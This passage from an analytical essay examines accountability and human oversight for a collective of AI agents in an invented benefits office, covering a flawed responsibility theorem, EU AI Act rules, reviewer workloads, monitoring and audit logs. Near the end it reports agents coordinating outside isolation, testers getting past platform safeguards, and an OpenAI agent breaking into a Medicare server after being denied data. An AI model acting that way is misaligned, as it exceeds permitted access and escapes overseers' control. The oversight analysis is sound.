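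The proof of the lemma contains a more serious mistake. Its main argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The argument is meant to show that each member's knowledge gives it little information about the loop's outcome, and that each member must therefore give that outcome a low probability. This doesn't follow. If 95% of claims with double payslips end up on hold, a caseworker who knows this can be 95% confident that the next one will be held, even if she has no idea how the fraud agent works. She could then bear up to 0.95 of the responsibility instead of 0.19, and three members who knew as much could together bear all of it.

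The appendix does not answer this objection. The limit in its first proof is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs anyway, plus a term for what a member knows. With a base rate of 0.95, that limit can't be lower than 0.95. But the base rate is missing from the final formula, and no step in the proof justifies removing it. The second proof, which deals with loops, treats the share of information a member has about an agent as the member's accuracy in predicting its actions. By this reasoning, a person with no information about a coin toss would never guess it correctly, but she would actually be right half the time.

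Limiting the theorem to rare outcomes would not rescue it, because its axioms also fail for rare outcomes in an ordinary office with no autonomous agents. If three clerks work in an office that loses one file in a hundred by pure chance, none of them can foresee a particular loss with a probability above 0.01, so together they can bear at most 0.03 of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga also offer a proof that legitimate shares always exist below the threshold, but it avoids cases like this by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. Without that assumption, there is no sharp boundary between systems that can have full accountability and systems that can't.

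The proof also needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. The appendix argues that every loop produces one, because an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the members respond. But the action can still change what they respond to. For example, an official who sets the fraud threshold may be outside the loop, but if she lowers the threshold, more claims go on hold. She has then helped to cause the outcome, so the attributability axiom should let her bear some of the responsibility.

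Even if we accept the proof, the threshold moves in a strange direction. It rises with the number of members, so larger loops come out easier to govern. With autonomy fixed at 0.81, as in the example, the formula gives these results:

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Most responsibility they can bear | Left unassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
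| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.83 | All of it | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | All of it | 0 |

Expanding the loop from three members to six would close the gap, because each new member can take another 0.19. But Thompson worried that involving more people makes responsibility harder to find. The non-vacuity axiom could help, since a minimum share of 0.25 would rule out the loop of six as well. However, Tibebu and Shemtaga do not specify the minimum, and their result about loop size depends on it being small.

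Tibebu and Shemtaga also report that 3,000 computer-generated networks all matched the theorem. Each network had five people and five AI agents, with random connections and random autonomy scores. The program calculated the unassigned share as 1 − n × (1 − autonomy) and checked whether it was above zero exactly when autonomy was above 1 − 1/n. These are the same condition written in two ways, so any exception would have been a bug in the program. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the experiments test internal consistency, not whether the model fits deployed systems. They did not measure autonomy in any real institution.

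The part of the argument that holds up is close to Thompson's older observation that individuals' fair shares of responsibility may not add up to the whole harm. Some of the practical advice is also sensible, particularly the suggestion that AI agents should not adapt to their human reviewers during a decision, because they could learn what a reviewer tends to let through. But the theorem gives no good reason to believe that audits stop working above a certain level of autonomy.

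### Responsibility in pieces

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees used a different formal model and reached a less dramatic result. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person can act intentionally, causally contributed to that feature, and could have done something less likely to contribute to it. The person need not have foreseen the outcome with any particular probability.

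They distinguish a void, where nobody is responsible for some feature of the outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features. In their example of a void, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and must guess between two equally likely venues, a station and a café. They guess differently and miss each other. Each is responsible for where they went, but nobody is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better way to make sure they met. In their example of fragmentation, an economics department is choosing between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie until the chair chooses Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the choice of field, because her vote helped create the tie and a vote for Charlie would have made a social choice theorist less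 likely. She isn't responsible for the choice of a man. The member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for the choice of a man but not for the choice of field.

Braham and van Hees prove that if no single person can force whatever outcome they like, a decision procedure can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. Their model assumes that people know the relevant facts about the decision they face, which staff in the benefits office may not. Still, the result fits the warehouse worker's case quite well. The team that accepted the intake agent answers for the misread payslip, a manager answers for the rule that held his money, and someone else answers for the queue. This division is useful to an investigator, but the worker would have to pursue three parties who can each blame the other two.

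### Answering by office

Under responsibility by office, the law makes the agency answer for decisions taken under its authority, whoever or whatever prepared them, and the agency deals with its staff and suppliers later. Albania's Constitutional Court took this position on Diella when it said that responsibility stays with the body the law gave the power to. The warehouse worker would then need to show that his award was wrong, but not which agent got it wrong or why.

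Where several organisations contributed to one harm, courts can use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the whole loss from any of them. If an agency and a software supplier are both liable for a loss of €1,000, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, though not twice, and the two can argue about the split between themselves. *The Accountability Horizon* cites this rule in support of its completeness axiom, which requires the parties' shares to add up to exactly 1, because the rule leaves no part of the harm uncovered. But each party is liable to the claimant for the whole loss, so from the claimant's side their shares add up to 2. The rule better supports another point in the paper, that the law already has ways of holding several parties responsible together.

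Paying claimants does not by itself make an agency improve, because the agency might treat compensation as a running cost and leave the fraud rule unchanged, especially if it pays only the few people who complain. A minister's formal responsibility can also become the empty ritual that Thompson describes. So responsibility by office works best when combined with Thompson's overseers inside the agency, who have the power to change the rule and answer for it if they don't. Supplier contracts also matter, because an agency that can't find out what its supplier changed will struggle to correct the error or recover the money.

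In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) take the hardest line against the idea that a responsibility gap is unavoidable. They use "ethics sink" to mean a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something as a moral agent. The Albanian government would create one if it told a losing bidder only that Diella had chosen the winner. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions about the software and the institution around it, such as choosing a system that keeps poor records or writing a procedure that names nobody. They consider an institution that leaves room for ethics sinks plainly negligent.

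Their alternative has three rules. Agencies should keep clear and fair lines of accountability that end with human beings, even when vendors or consultancies do the work. The people who rely on a system must be able to verify that it works correctly. Agencies should use AI only where it doesn't damage their faithful application of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides. The people held accountable need real discretion as well as something to lose. Otherwise they become what the researcher Madeleine Elish called "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a machine they couldn't control.

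Schmitz and Bryson believe that people will still be able to check a model's output even if nobody understands how the model works inside. An official can check whether software has correctly marked the disputed points in two documents by reading the documents. They reason that laws enter a bureaucracy and decisions leave it in a form people can read, so people can always compare the two. This is less reassuring when a collective of agents produces the decision. The warehouse worker's letter was readable, and the eligibility agent applied the income rule correctly to the figure it received. Someone had to follow the payslip through several agents to find the error, and the agency can't do this for everyone.

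The argument about ethics sinks is conceptual, so it can show that an agency could avoid them but not how many agencies will. Showing that they are avoidable is enough to answer Matthias, who claimed that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge the responsibility gap. It also means that people are more to blame for the gap, because someone could have designed the system to prevent it.

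### Could the collective itself be accountable?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List considers whether AI agents could bear some of the responsibility that has so far fallen only on the people around them. He points out that AI systems resemble companies and other organised groups, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and can make a difference to society. He tentatively defends the view that an AI system could, under certain conditions, be a responsible agent in the way that a company can.

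List argues that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of acting morally or someone has agreed to take on the liability. Benefits decisions are surely high-stakes, since they can determine whether people can pay their rent. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a liability agreement can plausibly fill the responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group that signs it responsible. That condition may be hard for a private company to meet, but a benefits agency already meets it because the law gave it the power that its agents use.

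The comparison with companies does not hold for sanctions. A fine leaves a company with less money for its owners and managers, which gives them a reason to change how it behaves. As Thompson wrote, penalties on an organisation fall on its members. A collective made up only of software has no members who would miss the money. It also has no money unless someone gives it some, so the agency would pay the fine from its own budget. Fining a public agency is awkward too, because taxpayers fund it, but its officials can at least lose their jobs or face questions in parliament.

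Modifying or deleting an agent may protect the public, but Schmitz and Bryson argue that it is not punishment. Designers can make an agent respond to incentives, and can just as easily remove the response. An operator can also erase the agent's memory of what it was supposed to avoid, and the agent may not have anything like a fear of deletion. Schmitz and Bryson compare modifying or deleting an agent to swatting a fly, which does not hold the fly responsible.

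Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful about accountable software agents, though the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Schillemans, whom they cite, divides accountability into three phases: information, debate, and judgment or sanction. A well-designed agent could help considerably with the first two by deciding in advance which records to keep, answering questions about its actions and pointing out circumstances that excuse a failure. If the fraud agent could show an appeal body that it had relied on an income figure from the intake agent, the body might find the misread payslip in minutes. But whether a sanction has any effect on the agent depends on the people who design and maintain it, so a forum needs to reach those people.

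The most useful sanction for a governing AI collective may be to take away its authority over some class of decisions. This sanction doesn't depend on whether the agents care about it. It would meet the looser test of "consequences" that Bovens preferred, and it would stop the same error from recurring if the agency had enough people to take over the work. The collective can't impose this sanction on itself, so a minister, a court or a legislature would have to order the agency to do it.

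## Can human reviewers keep real control of the decisions?

Human reviewers can control the decisions that they have enough time to examine and enough evidence to judge. An office that makes 40,000 decisions a day can give reviewers that time and evidence for only a small share of them, so most of its human control has to come from supervising the process.

This question has better evidence than most about governing AI collectives, because researchers have run experiments and studied systems in use. But nearly all of the evidence concerns people who get a recommendation from a single tool.

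### Before the decision, by sample, or over the whole process

When review comes before a decision takes effect, the software prepares an award or a refusal, and a person must approve it. This is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. It can catch a mistake before it harms the claimant, but it takes staff time for every decision.

In review by sampling, staff examine only some decisions, chosen at random or because they look risky. The rest take effect without anyone reading them.

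A person who supervises the whole process uses individual files mainly as examples. She watches error rates, waiting times and differences between groups of claimants, and she can ask for a rule change or stop an agent. She might never hear of the warehouse worker with the misread payslip, but she could notice that people with double payslips wait for weeks. A reviewer who had to approve his award could have corrected his income the same day, while one who checked only a sample of files would have found the error only by luck.

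### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, puts some systems that control access to essential public services in this category. The invented benefits office's system would very probably qualify.

Article 14 deals mainly with how the supplier designs the system. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build safeguards into the product, identify others for the agency to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

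- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led one to reject it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

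When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. There is no similar requirement for two people to confirm decisions about benefits.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

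Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload per reviewer. Both also deal with one system at a time. If the office treats each agent as a separate system, a reviewer could have every power in Article 14 over the eligibility agent and still never see the payslip that the intake agent misread.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the group of high-risk uses that includes public services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates in a law that took effect in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

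The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in use only if someone significantly changes their design after the start date. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain existing systems that public authorities use. An office that started using its agents in mid-2027 might therefore run them for three years before it had to comply.

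### Can people do what the law asks of them?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies to the review of individual cases, not to supervision of the whole process.

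Green's first objection to human oversight is that people can't reliably do it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green thinks this is harder than making the prediction unaided. In the research he reviews, people often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. Police in London, for instance, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges have tended to err in the other direction, overriding recommendations to release defendants and detaining them instead. Training can reduce automation bias, but it didn't eliminate it in the studies Green cites. That is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on keeping people aware of the bias.

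An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues supports him. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others got a generic one that discriminated. The professionals followed both systems equally often, in about 55% of cases, so human review did not stop the generic system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission's own account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

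The professionals failed to separate good advice from bad, but they did not blindly obey the AI. An earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024) describes the overseers as largely ignoring its advice, and 55% agreement is barely above chance if each decision was a choice between two candidates. Telling the professionals to trust the AI less would not have helped them tell good advice from bad.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports experiments in which people, with repeated use, came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is weaker evidence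 than the hiring and lending experiment. But it suggests that reviewers could look more alert in a short trial than they will be after a year. Reviewers may also lose the skill to do the work themselves.

In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff using the child-welfare screening tool were able to override many of its errors, according to a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues that Green cites. The result is hard to dismiss because the staff were handling real cases. They may have done better because they could consider the report about the child as well as the score.

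I think human control depends a lot on whether a reviewer can check the output at the time. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most of Green's evidence about judges concerns forecasts like this. But a caseworker can check a figure against a payslip. Green's objection is therefore stronger against reviewing the fraud agent's risk ratings than against reviewing the intake agent's figures. Even when reviewers can check an output, they may not do so.

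### Does requiring a reviewer make bad systems acceptable?

Green's second objection is that a required human check gives governments a false sense of security and lets them adopt systems they should have rejected. His example is a man whom Detroit police arrested solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of all three companies behind the software blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had chosen to use it.

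Green finds a similar problem in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing his score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld his sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough to do that.

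This second objection is harder to test than the first. Green gives telling examples, but he has no count of the systems that governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human check. Some agencies might have bought the same software and used it without any human review. Green doesn't recommend that, nor does he want to ban algorithms from government.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would instead require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to show by experiment that its staff can do the checking it plans to rely on. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would give the algorithm the main role only where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, which might include applying an income limit to a verified figure. Deciding whether a claimant lied about his income needs much more discretion,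 so Green would leave it to people unless rigorous research showed that the software helped them.

### Twenty reviewers and 40,000 decisions

Suppose the benefits office has 20 reviewers, and each has 360 minutes a day for files after meetings and breaks. Together they have 7,200 minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check 720 of the day's 40,000 decisions.

| Arrangement | Decisions checked each day | Time for each |
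| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 reviewers make proper checks | 720 (1.8%) | 10 minutes |
| 20 reviewers look at everything | 40,000 (100%) | 10.8 seconds |
| About 1,111 reviewers make proper checks | 40,000 (100%) | 10 minutes |

In 10.8 seconds a reviewer can read a name, an amount and a recommendation, but she can't open three payslips and compare them with the form. Better tools would help, but even if they cut a proper check to two minutes, the 20 reviewers could still check only 3,600 decisions, or 9% of the total.

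More checking can add more errors than it removes. Suppose that one decision in a hundred is wrong, so the 720 files contain about seven errors. The reviewers catch six of them but also overturn 5% of the 713 correct decisions, which adds about 36 errors. To reduce the total number of errors, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 120. These rates are made up, but they show why a high number of overrides is poor evidence of control. Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign of rubber-stamping, which it may be, but it may also mean that the software is usually right.

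Sampling is much better at measuring errors than at preventing them. If reviewers check 720 randomly chosen files in a day and find seven errors, the office can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 0.5% and 2%. After five such days, the range narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. But about 393 of each day's 400 wrong decisions still go through unchecked.

A random sample can also miss a problem that badly affects a small group. Say that 200 of the day's claims include a payslip covering two pay periods, and the intake agent misreads half of them. The sample will contain three or four such claims and about two of the errors, which reviewers could easily take for isolated mistakes. The office could sample more files from this group, but only if someone already suspected a problem there. If the fraud agent chooses which files people review, they may never see the mistakes it makes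 with high confidence. Another AI system could choose the files instead, but someone would have to check that system too.

### Supervising the process as it runs

In this example, correcting how the intake agent reads double payslips would prevent about 100 errors a day, whereas the sample finds two. Supervising the whole process is therefore far more effective than checking files when a fault repeats, provided that someone has the job of looking for patterns.

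In the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, it was often unclear who would have this job after a project was approved. Most of the agencies handled AI through structures built for older digital projects, and only one of the six officials mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. The officials often described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before the compliance unit saw them. This may well stop some bad projects, but a team that expects a fight at every approval also has a reason not to report later that its system behaves differently from what the team promised.

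Schmitz and colleagues conclude that continuous supervision has to move closer to the departments that use the agents, with some central control remaining. Their argument is convincing about who has the relevant knowledge, since a benefits caseworker is more likely than a data-protection officer to know that double payslips exist, but less convincing about whether those departments have time to supervise. The same officials said that staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as an extra burden. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that an agent could influence the judgment of the workers who are supposed to oversee it.

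The officials reported better results where people from different units worked together, for example in steering teams that included governance staff from the start. For the benefits office, this could mean a small team with a caseworker, an engineer and someone from data protection. The team would need access to all the agents' records and would have to meet even when no one had proposed a new project. Schmitz and colleagues also advise separate tools for technical experts and subject experts. For example, a caseworker can do more with a list of claimants whose recorded income suddenly doubled than with a graph of model performance.

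### When review works

Reviewers first need enough time, so an office with 20 of them has to choose which decisions they review. If the office held no more than 700 claims a day on suspicion of fraud, they could check every hold properly. They would then have almost no time for anything else, and the office would have to rely on supervising the process to find wrong awards that nobody had flagged. It makes sense to give priority to decisions that do serious harm or are irreversible.

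The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agents. In the warehouse worker's file, the eligibility agent's calculation and the fraud agent's warning would look like two reasons to believe the higher income, but both rest on the same misread payslip. Showing the caseworker the payslip is more useful than showing her the software's explanation. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and some in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The office could hide the recommended award until the caseworker has entered the income herself, though this would take longer than clicking "approve".

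Reviewers need the authority to correct the actual mistake. A caseworker who can release the man's payment but not correct his income can't put things right. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. In *Accountability*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says only that agencies "should consider" the power to override and records of the decision-maker's reasoning.

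Finally, disagreeing with the software must not be harder for the reviewer than agreeing with it. Some of the policies Green cites, including Allegheny County's, require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. An office could balance this by also asking for written reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agrees with the software. Spatola warns that productivity targets have a similar effect, because they make it rational for staff to accept what the system gives them. A reviewer with 360 minutes and a target of 36 files falls three files behind if she spends 40 minutes sorting out one double payslip. The office should count those 40 minutes as work done.

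## What must auditors, legislatures and courts be able to see?

Even a good team of reviewers would leave most decisions at the invented benefits office unread, so outside bodies can't assume that anyone has looked at a given file. To find a mistake like the misread payslip, they need to follow a case through every agent that handled it, compare the agents' records with the documents the claimant sent, and rerun the system to see what would have changed the result. They also need an audit right, a legal power to inspect records, test the system and question the people who run it.

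The case for such access when agents work together rests on political theory, technical proposals and worked examples. A 2026 breach at Services Australia, the country's social services agency, adds some real-world evidence about who finds out first when an agent misbehaves.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to watch government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agency for them. Patrols take work even when there is nothing to find. Alarms shift much of that work to the people affected, so a legislature that rarely patrols may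 still be overseeing agencies.

One example of a patrol is the Australian parliament's public accounts committee, which examined whether the policies on AI use across the federal government were fit for purpose (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). A similar committee would learn little about the benefits office from its policies, because the income rule was sound. It would need staff who could search the agents' records, and the will to use them. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) reports that committees in Congress tend to pay less attention to the executive when the president's party controls the chamber. An audit office that can start its own inquiries depends less on who won the last election.

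Fire-alarm oversight depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong. The warehouse worker knew that his money was late, but a claimant who gets a slightly reduced award on time may never notice. People also need a way to complain outside the system. The appeals agent put the worker's appeal in the slow queue, so a legislature that counted successful appeals would have seen no problem. A complaint to an ombudsman or a member of parliament would have bypassed that agent.

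Colin McCubbins, in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, argues that both forms of oversight, patrols and alarms, weaken when algorithms make decisions. McCubbins is a privacy engineer at Google whose father co-wrote the 1984 article. Patrols need inspectors who can read each system's code, and each agency may have built its system differently. Alarms may achieve little because even a model's engineers often can't explain a particular result. He expects that officials will then choose between keeping the system and scrapping it, and will do little to improve it. He recommends running government algorithms on standard infrastructure with common controls over data and deployment.

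Standard infrastructure would help inspectors. But McCubbins is too pessimistic about repairs, because the office could correct the intake agent's payslip error without explaining what happened inside the model.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They describe how each could work but do not test any of them, and they call for more research on whether each is feasible.

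An agent identifier marks an action as the work of an AI agent, and can specify which one. When an agent sends a request to a database, the identifier could be a short label attached to the request. It could also lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's permissions, earlier incidents and the people or companies responsible for it. In the benefits office, an identifier would show that the income figure came from the intake agent rather than a caseworker, but not that the figure was wrong. Agents can also create other agents to do part of a task, and Chan and colleagues warn that there is no established method for detecting this.

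Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen, so it can stop some of them before they do harm. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on using a certain tool. It can't catch a problem that becomes visible only months later. A monitor can also work without keeping any record of what it checks, much as a messaging service can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. An office with excellent monitoring could therefore have no records to show an auditor.

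The benefits office's monitoring agent had a different weakness, because it looked at each agent separately. Chan and colleagues suggest combining information from several agents, since behaviour that is harmless in one agent may cause harm when many do it. To detect price-fixing, a monitor might look for prices that move together. The benefits office could count how many payment holds depend on a figure that the intake agent extracted.

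Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools and sometimes changes to its memory. They let an investigator reconstruct events that nobody recognised as a problem at the time. The organisation running the agent can log everything the agent receives and does. The owner of a database that the agent uses sees only the requests sent to the database, but can better see their effect on it. Detailed logs cost more to store and analyse, and they expose more personal information. Short retention periods make slow harms hard to trace, especially if a new agent has replaced the one that caused them.

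Logs can also miss communication outside the channels the designers planned for. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### One stopped payment in five logs

Suppose the warehouse worker's third payslip shows €2,900 for two pay periods, and he correctly wrote €1,450 a month on his form. The five agents' logs might then contain these entries.

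| Agent | Entry in its log | Result of checking that agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Payslip 3: €2,900, one month | The amount matches the payslip |
| Eligibility | Income €2,900; award reduced from €600 to €250 | It applied the income rule correctly |
| Fraud | Form says €1,450, record says €2,900; medium risk | The two figures do differ |
| Payment | Medium risk; €250 held | It must hold medium-risk claims |
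| Appeals | No final decision; appeal premature; slow queue | There is no final decision on file |

An auditor could approve all five entries. Even the check on the intake agent passes if it compares only the amount, because the mistake is in the period. To connect the entries, the auditor needs a case number that appears in every log. If the intake agent files by document, the payment agent by transaction and the appeals agent by complaint, someone has to match the records first. A common log like the United Arab Emirates' control tower could avoid that step.

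The combined log would still show only the order of events. To find the cause, the auditor could rerun the claim with an income of €1,450. If the award returns to €600 and the hold disappears, the misread payslip caused both problems. The auditor could then restore the wrong income and stop the payment agent from holding medium-risk claims. The man would be paid on time but would get only €250, so changing the hold rule would hide the error without correcting it. For both tests, the auditor needs the versions of the agents that handled the original claim and the information each agent received.

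Finding the other victims is harder. An auditor can't search the logs for payslips covering two periods, because the intake agent recorded them as covering one. The auditor could instead search for claims where the recorded income is almost exactly twice the figure on the form. People who understate their income would presumably do so by many different amounts, so a cluster at exactly double would suggest a reading error. The auditor would then need to check some of the payslips to confirm this. If the office had deleted the originals and kept only the extracted figures, the logs would be consistent and nobody could prove them wrong.

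### Outputs, records and the model

An auditor with access only to outputs can read decisions, compare groups of claimants and submit test claims. Test claims for two people with the same income, one of whom has a double payslip, would reveal the fault but not which agent caused it. This kind of access requires the supplier to reveal few secrets, though a contract could still forbid testing or publishing the results. It also limits what testers can conclude. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, got past the safeguards on all four commercial AI platforms they covertly tested but ran too few trials to compare them.

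Internal records include the logs, the agents' instructions, the fraud threshold, test results and a history of changes. They can show who chose the threshold and what that person knew. But under some contracts, some of these records will no longer exist when an auditor asks for them. Chan and colleagues describe suppliers that offer business customers a service without logging, or let them delete logs after a set time. Google kept logs for 72 hours under its no-logging terms at the time. Such terms protect confidential information, such as payslips that claimants have good reason not to want a technology company to keep. The benefits office should therefore keep its own protected copy of the records. Without one, it may be impossible to reconstruct a decision that a claimant appeals three months later.

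Access to the model lets an auditor rerun old cases, change one detail at a time and test kinds of claims that rarely appear in the records. Suppliers have the strongest commercial reasons to refuse this access. An audit office could test the model on the supplier's computers without taking a copy, but only if the supplier has kept the version used for the decisions being audited. A contract could require the supplier to keep each version for as long as people can appeal against decisions made with it. Access to the model alone would not show what the office that used it did with the results, such as holding the warehouse worker's payment.

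Courts, legislatures and auditors need different records. A court hearing one claim needs the whole file, including the payslip and the claimant's name. A legislature can do much of its work with totals, provided it also sees the choices behind them, such as the fraud threshold. An audit office needs to search many cases. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each body only the information it needs for a legitimate purpose, and removing names or providing only totals where possible. This works well when investigators know what they are looking for, but at the benefits office nobody knew to ask about double payslips, so an auditor restricted to approved searches might never find them. A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor search all the records with names removed, and identify claimants only when it needs to open their documents.

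Secrecy sometimes has a public purpose too. If the office published its exact fraud rules, some people could use them to avoid detection. Auditors and courts should still be able to see the rules, but they should handle them confidentially.

Even a good contract may not give the auditor access, because contracts normally give rights to the agency that signed them. Legislation can extend an audit right to suppliers and to companies that have no contract with the agency. Services Australia has met this problem with data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency's own plans state it has no legal power to make third parties share information about a breach affecting the credentials it issues. The federal auditor recommended giving the agency new powers.

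### What government audits have found

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. It checked them against a framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights. Three met all the basic requirements. The audit shows that a national audit office can inspect working systems as well as policies. But the court assessed each algorithm separately, which is too narrow an approach for agents that work together.

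Auditors first have to know that a system exists. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only 17% of them, about four agencies, disclosed that they did so. The reviewers could not tell from public information whether another 74% used the technology. Some of those agencies may never have used their authority, but reviewers can't distinguish them from agencies that automate decisions without disclosing it. That is a good reason to let reviewers look inside the agencies. *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that agencies must already publish information about their decision-making powers.

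The United States has a much fuller list. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. An auditor can start from a list like this, but it may not show when two of the systems write to the same database.

The Australian National Audit Office counted 6,042 privacy incidents at Services Australia over three years, and 57 completed privacy impact assessments, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. It rated the agency's privacy management "partly effective" and found deficiencies in areas including data matching and record-keeping. This was not an audit of algorithms, but anyone tracing a claim through several agents would depend on the agency's data matching and records. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that an earlier audit had also rated the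 agency's arrangements for cyber incidents "partly effective", two years before an AI agent got into one of its websites.

### The Services Australia breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

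The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

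OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tips. Staff checked it once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

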